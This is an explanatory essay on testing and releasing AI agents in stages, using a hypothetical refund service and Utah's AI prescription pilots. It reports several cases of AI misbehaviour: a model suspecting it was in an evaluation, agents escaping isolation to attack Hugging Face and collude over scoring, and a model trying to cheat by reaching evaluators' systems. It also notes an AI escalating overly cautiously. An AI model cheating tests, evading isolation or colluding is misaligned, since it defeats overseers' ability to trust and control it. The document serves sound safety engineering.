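*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks, using an agent running GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Most general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than it did with people.

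This may be because simulated customers write differently from people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 and 29 percent for people. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often began with a vague request. If the customer provides every detail, testers can't tell whether the agent would ask for a missing one, such as which of two lamps is broken. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers were more likely than people to suggest another approach and less likely to complain.

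Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 retail tasks so that the agent had succeeded with the simulator in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of five runs, with three tasks at each level. The agent's average with the simulator was therefore 50 percent, close to its 45 percent with participants from the United States. But on the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 31 percent of people, and on the tasks at the 60 percent level it succeeded with only 39 percent. Some of the gap at the 0 percent level probably comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent that solves a task 30 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks may have ended up at that level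 by chance.

The agent succeeded on 51 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator predicted results much less accurately for the second group. A shop that tests with one simulated customer could miss that its service works worse for some real customers.

The choice of model to simulate the customer changes the result. The same agent's success rate across all the retail tasks was 67 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator between two releases could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

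Making simulators behave more like people has proved difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits came closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 71 to 65 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately. Models trained to imitate users did no better. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users outside customer service too, in coding and writing tasks.

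Participants in both τ-bench studies played customers from a script, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulated ones. It makes sense for the shop to use simulated customers to compare many versions of its agents, then have people try a smaller set of easy and hard cases. If the versions rank differently with people, the simulated ranking is a poor basis for choosing between them.

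The shop also has to simulate the systems around its agents. A simulated payment provider that answers every request within a second never produces the delayed payments that agents handle worst. It may also keep honoring idempotency keys after a day, when the real provider would have deleted them. The shop can measure the real delays and rules and add them to the simulation, but it can't simulate behavior it doesn't know about.

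### Wrong answer keys and recognized tests

Automatic tests compare the final state with an answer key, and the key can be wrong. The Princeton group left out some of τ-bench's airline tasks because of known errors in their keys. If five of 100 keys are wrong, an agent that does everything right scores 95. An agent that scores 97 must have made mistakes that match at least two of the wrong keys.

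People who used the agent often disagreed with τ-bench's verdicts. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged 71 percent of the officially failed conversations to be successful, and 33 percent of the officially successful ones to be failures or only partial successes. Some of those answer keys may still be right, because customers may well be satisfied with a refund that breaks the shop's rules, or dissatisfied when the agent correctly refuses a request. The shop therefore needs both the customer's opinion and a check against its rules. It should also have a second person solve each test case independently, starting with those that every agent fails.

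An agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### When the test itself does harm

An agent under test can act on real systems if the test environment gives it a way to reach them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

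In a smaller case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The shop should therefore run a known correct solution before a test to make sure the task can be solved. A fault-injection test needs particular care because it deliberately blocks the normal route, and an agent may look for another. If a broken tool leaves no permitted way to finish, the test must count an honest report of the problem as a success.

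Isolation has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Besides separate credentials, the test needs a network that blocks all outside connections except those on a short list. The scoring program and answer keys belong on a separate machine that the agents can't reach. If several agents run at once, each needs its own environment, unless the test is about their cooperation. Before letting an agent in, the shop should try to break out of the environment itself. Someone outside the test must be able to see unexpected connections and stop every run at once. The shop should also replace real customers' addresses in the refund service's test data, so that an agent that finds a working mail server can't email customers about refunds they won't receive.

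## Releasing in stages

Even careful tests leave out some of the customers, data and outside services that the refund service will encounter in real use. The shop can limit the damage from what its tests missed by giving a new version real work gradually. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend four stages: simple simulations, tests in an isolated but realistic environment, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. They argue that the possible harm should grow from stage to stage, so that most failures appear while people can still contain and reverse them. If the results of one stage don't fit those of an earlier one, the organization should find out why before it continues.

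Reid and colleagues also suggest a safety factor for simulations. If 1 percent of simulated refunds fail and the shop chooses a factor of three, it should plan for 3 percent to fail in real use. The shop has to choose the factor by judging how realistic the simulation is. The scheme is based on reasoning about what tests can measure, as nobody has compared staged and unstaged releases of agents in an experiment.

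### Six stages for the refund service

The shop could release a new version in six stages. The numbers below are examples for a shop that sends 500 refunds a day.

| Stage | What the new version does | Condition for entering | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Reworks past cases with stored replies | It passes the fault-injection tests | Any wrong refund without an explanation returns it to the developers |
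| Shadow run | Works on live cases while the harness records its actions without carrying them out | It settles 1,000 past cases, and people can explain every difference from the original outcome | It mishandles a kind of case that the replay didn't contain |
| Approval | Sends each refund after a clerk agrees | It matches the clerks' decisions in 98 percent of 500 live cases | Clerks correct more than 2 percent of its proposals in a week |
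| Canary release | Sends 25 refunds a day without approval, none above 50 euros | Clerks approve 300 refunds without a serious correction | It pays one customer twice, or makes more errors than the old version |
| Wider limits | Sends larger refunds or handles more cases | It sends 300 clean refunds under the old limit | It makes a serious error under the new limit |
| Sampled review | Handles all permitted cases, and a clerk checks 5 percent afterwards | Each kind of refund has passed the earlier stages | The error rate in the sample rises, or the shop changes the model, a prompt or a tool |

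In a replay, the harness gives the agents stored customer messages and the replies that tools returned at the time. The shop can run thousands of old cases overnight and find those that the previous version handled correctly but the new one doesn't. It can also run each case several times to see whether the result is stable. But the archive holds only the tool replies requested in the original case, so if the new records agent requests a delivery photo that nobody looked at then, the harness has no reply to give it.

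A shadow run tests the new version on live cases, with this week's products, current data formats and real delays, while clerks or the old version still do the actual work. However, it can't show the consequences of the new version's actions. When the payment agent requests a refund, the harness has to invent a reply. If the reply is always "paid", the agent never meets a rejected or delayed payment. Meanwhile, a clerk sends the real 40 euros, and the checking agent may find a payment that doesn't match its own records. Customers don't answer the new version's questions either, so if the intake agent asks one at step 5 of a 40-step case, the remaining 35 steps are partly simulated.

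Shadow runs can also cause trouble. They add lookups to the order system, which may already be busy, and any action the harness fails to block will reach a real customer. The shop should therefore give the shadow agents read-only credentials and limit how many lookups they can make.

Once clerks approve refunds, real money moves, and the agents receive the provider's actual replies. The clerk should work out the right amount before seeing the agents' proposal, because people tend to accept automated recommendations. But this stage makes the agents look better than they are, because the clerk stops wrong amounts before they affect later steps, and the wait for approval separates payments that would otherwise happen at the same time. Reid and colleagues warn that close oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear when people are less involved.

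In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real work before it takes on the rest. This is the first stage that shows how the agents handle money when nobody checks their decisions beforehand. If software outside the agents limits them to 25 refunds a day of at most 50 euros each, the shop can lose no more than 1,250 euros a day in refunds.

Google's guidance for its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, recommends comparing a canary with a control group that runs the old version at the same time. If the shop compared the canary with last week's results, it could mistake the effect of a holiday rush for a fault in the new version. The shop also has to count the canary's failures separately, because a canary that handles 5 percent of all cases and fails on 20 percent of them raises the overall failure rate by only about one percentage point.

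A canary takes longer to reveal small changes than large ones. Suppose the old version gets 2 percent of refunds wrong and the new one 4 percent. With 300 cases each, the shop would expect 6 errors from the old version and 12 from the new one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. It would need about 1,000 cases per version to have a good chance of telling them apart.

Success with small refunds is also weak evidence about large ones, which may involve several deliveries or furniture with missing parts. When the shop widens the limits, it should raise either the amount or the share of cases, but not both at once, so it can tell which change caused a new failure. Only 20 of its 500 daily refunds exceed 100 euros. Even if the new version handled all 20, the shop would need 15 days to observe 300 large refunds.

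Sampled review can show that errors have become more common, for example after a change in the order system, but it usually misses isolated failures. A 5 percent sample has a 5 percent chance of including any one faulty refund, and a fault has to occur 14 times before the sample is more likely than not to include an instance of it. The shop should therefore also review every complaint and every unusually large refund. If a language model does the reviewing, Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking its judgments against people's whenever the agents' tasks, layout or models change.

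### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a record of that length with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

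| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a fault that strikes once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so after 300 clean refunds the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 1 percent. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

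The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If the shop notices only half of them, 300 apparently successful refunds provide only as much evidence as 150 fully checked ones, and the bound rises from 1 to 2 percent.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A version that fails on 1 percent of refunds has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the shop responds to each failure with a change that doesn't fix the cause, then restarts the count, the chance that at least one of ten attempts reaches 300 is about 40 percent. The shop should therefore record failed attempts and find the cause of each failure before it starts a new count.

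Real runs are rarely independent, because refunds on the same day share conditions such as the server load. If the runs come in groups of m, and any two runs in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n runs provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 runs in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 3,000/6.8, or roughly 440. The upper bound is then about 0.7 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Statisticians derived this formula for the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide when no run has failed. But it shows why the shop should spread its runs over many different days. In groups of five, the same 3,000 runs would count for about 1,670.

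Clustering changed the conclusion in a study of self-driving cars. Pan and colleagues analyzed how often test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to decline slightly from month to month, but the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the decline from no change.

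### Conflicts that a small release misses

Some failures occur only when two agents running the new version work on the same data. Suppose the shop has grown to 1,000 payment agents and gives 10 of them the new version. Only 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs of agents then consist of two new agents. In general, if a share s of the agents runs the new version, about s² of the pairs consist of two new agents, so giving it to 1 percent of the agents produces about one such pair in 10,000. If a full release would cause 100 collisions a day between new agents, and agents meet at random, the canary would produce about one collision in 100 days.

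Conflicts between a new agent and an old one show up much sooner, because these mixed pairs make up 2 percent of all pairs. A canary release can therefore reveal problems that would disappear once every agent has the new version, and miss problems that would start only at that point.

The shop can improve the odds by giving the new version all the cases from 1 percent of customers, so that the agents sharing those customers' tickets all run the new version. The canary would then produce about 1 percent of the conflicts over tickets, or one a day in this example. It still wouldn't reveal conflicts over something all customers share, such as the provider's limit on requests per minute. To find those, the shop needs a full-size load test with a simulated provider.

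### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah uses similar stages for AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne under physicians' oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

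To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the first 100 cases pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 cases without a failure, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or one patient in 167. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10 percent.

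The first stage has two conditions for advancing: agreement with physicians and the absence of harm. Only agreement measures the AI's own decisions. Two physicians can stop the AI's mistakes during this stage, so the absence of harm is weak evidence about what will happen when the AI prescribes directly.

The pilot's narrow limits probably protect patients more than the case counts do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk medicines applied to the skin. It must refuse or refer minors, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and severe cases. Like the refund service's 50-euro cap, these limits keep most mistakes small. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review, and a missed benchmark stops it from advancing.

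An earlier pilot by the company Doctronic shows why it matters which cases are counted together. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required physicians to review renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. But 250 cases spread over so many medicines could leave some with one case or none. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. 250 prescriptions without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 1.2 percent for that group. The refund service could likewise count broken goods and late deliveries separately.

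Doctronic's early results also show that passing a threshold can depend on how agreement is counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post on the state's first review of the pilot, gives 97 percent, counting every case where at least one of two physicians agreed. The system would meet a 95 percent threshold only by the second measure.

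The two figures also give a rough estimate of how often the physicians agreed with each other. If both figures describe the same cases, and the 91 percent is an average over single reviews, then both physicians rejected the AI's recommendation in 3 percent of cases and only one did in 12 percent. They would therefore have agreed in 88 percent of cases. This fits slides in which the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

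A threshold can therefore be too strict for even a good system to meet. In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement with a physician on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. If physicians differ over these requests as much as they seem to have in Doctronic's pilot, a second physician would fail the test. The shop should have two clerks judge the same refunds independently before it decides how closely its agents must agree with a clerk.

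### Version changes during open cases

Reid and colleagues point out that a changed prompt or a new tool in effect creates a different agent. Pan and colleagues likewise say that evidence about a system may stop being valid when its model, prompt or tools change, so its owner has to document the change and retest whatever it affects. Suppose the refund service has completed 3,000 clean runs, but the shop changed the payment agent's instructions after every 300. The current version then has only 300 clean runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent but not one above 0.1 percent. Restarting the count after every small correction would be excessive, but the shop needs a reason to believe that the older runs still apply.

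The shop may also release a new version in the middle of a case, for example while a customer takes two days to send a photo of the broken lamp. If the old agents stored amounts in euros and the new ones use cents, the new payment agent would read "40" in the open ticket and send 40 cents. Both versions could have passed every test, because no test began a case with one and finished it with the other.

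The shop can avoid this by letting each case finish on the version that started it. Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system describes what the company calls a rainbow deployment. Anthropic gradually moves traffic from the old version to the new one while keeping both running, so an update doesn't disrupt agents in the middle of their work.

This also has drawbacks. The shop has to run and monitor two versions, and a known fault in the old one continues until its last case closes. Because the versions share the ticket database, each must be able to read what the other writes. If a case does have to change versions, both need to produce the same idempotency key for the same refund.

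### The limits of rollback

A rollback returns the service to its earlier version. For new cases this can take seconds, because the harness only has to send them to the old agents. Open cases are harder, since the old agents may not understand tickets that the new ones have changed. The shop can prepare for this by changing the ticket format in two releases. In the first, the agents can read the new format but still write the old one. In the second, they start to write the new format. If the second release fails, the shop can return to the first, which can still read every ticket.

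A rollback doesn't reverse the refunds and emails the new version has already sent. The harness should store a version number with every action so that the shop can tell which cases the faulty version handled. A clerk can then find the wrong refunds and send customers what they are still owed.

The number of such cases depends on how long a fault stays hidden. If customers who received too little take ten days to complain, the faulty version will have sent 250 refunds by then at 25 a day, or 5,000 at 500 a day. The shop should therefore keep each limit in place for longer than failures usually take to appear, even if it reaches the required number of clean runs sooner. Nolla's pilot has a similar rule, under which the first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks.

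Rollback also fails if the new version didn't cause the problem. For example, if the order system changes its data format, the old agents may misread it just as the new ones did. In that case, the shop should stop payments until someone finds the cause.

### Delay and false comfort

Staging also delays the benefits of a useful system. At 25 refunds a day, the shop would need 120 days to see 3,000. Suppose clerks get 3 percent of refunds wrong and the new version would get only 1 percent wrong. While the canary handles 25 of the 500 daily refunds, clerks make about 9.5 avoidable errors a day on the other 475, or 1,140 over the 120 days. The shop may never count these errors because they are part of its usual error rate.

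The Utah pilots provide some evidence of this drawback. After about three months, every Doctronic renewal still needed a physician's authorization, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office knew of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. In the state's first review, which Marginal Revolution quotes, the AI passed 28 percent of cases to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians judged 31 percent of these escalations overly cautious, which is about 9 percent of all cases. The state considered this caution appropriate for a new system.

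The shop can shorten the delay without skipping a stage, because the bound depends on the number of runs, not days. It could start with 25 refunds a day and have 300 clean ones after 12 days, which would rule out failure rates above 1 percent. Then it could raise the number to 250 a day and handle another 3,000 in 12 days. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the highest the first 300 runs allow, the larger release would produce 2.5 wrong refunds a day of at most 50 euros each. Even with a ten-day wait for complaints after each step, this takes 44 days instead of 120.

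Others object that staging withdraws human oversight too readily. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, criticizes pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" after an initial set of cases. The statistics support part of this criticism. In the third stage of Nolla's pilot, the monthly sample would miss an isolated error nine times out of ten unless the error led to an escalation or a side effect. But continuous review can lead to approval fatigue. Full review makes sense for decisions that could do serious harm, and sampling makes sense for the rest.

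Neither kind of review gives much protection against rare disasters. If the payment agent makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 runs, a trial of 3,000 runs has a 3 percent chance of revealing it. The shop then has an 84 percent chance of at least one such mistake in the first year at 500 refunds a day. It would need 300,000 clean runs, or 600 days at full volume, to rule out failure rates above one in 100,000.

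People may mistake a successful trial for evidence about such events. Reid and colleagues ask what happens if a test misses critical failures and an organization still uses its results to justify deployment. The shop has to guard against a mistake this rare with limits that work the first time it happens, such as a daily cap on payments and credentials that can't delete records. A clean canary release is a reason to give the agents more refunds to handle, but not to remove those limits.
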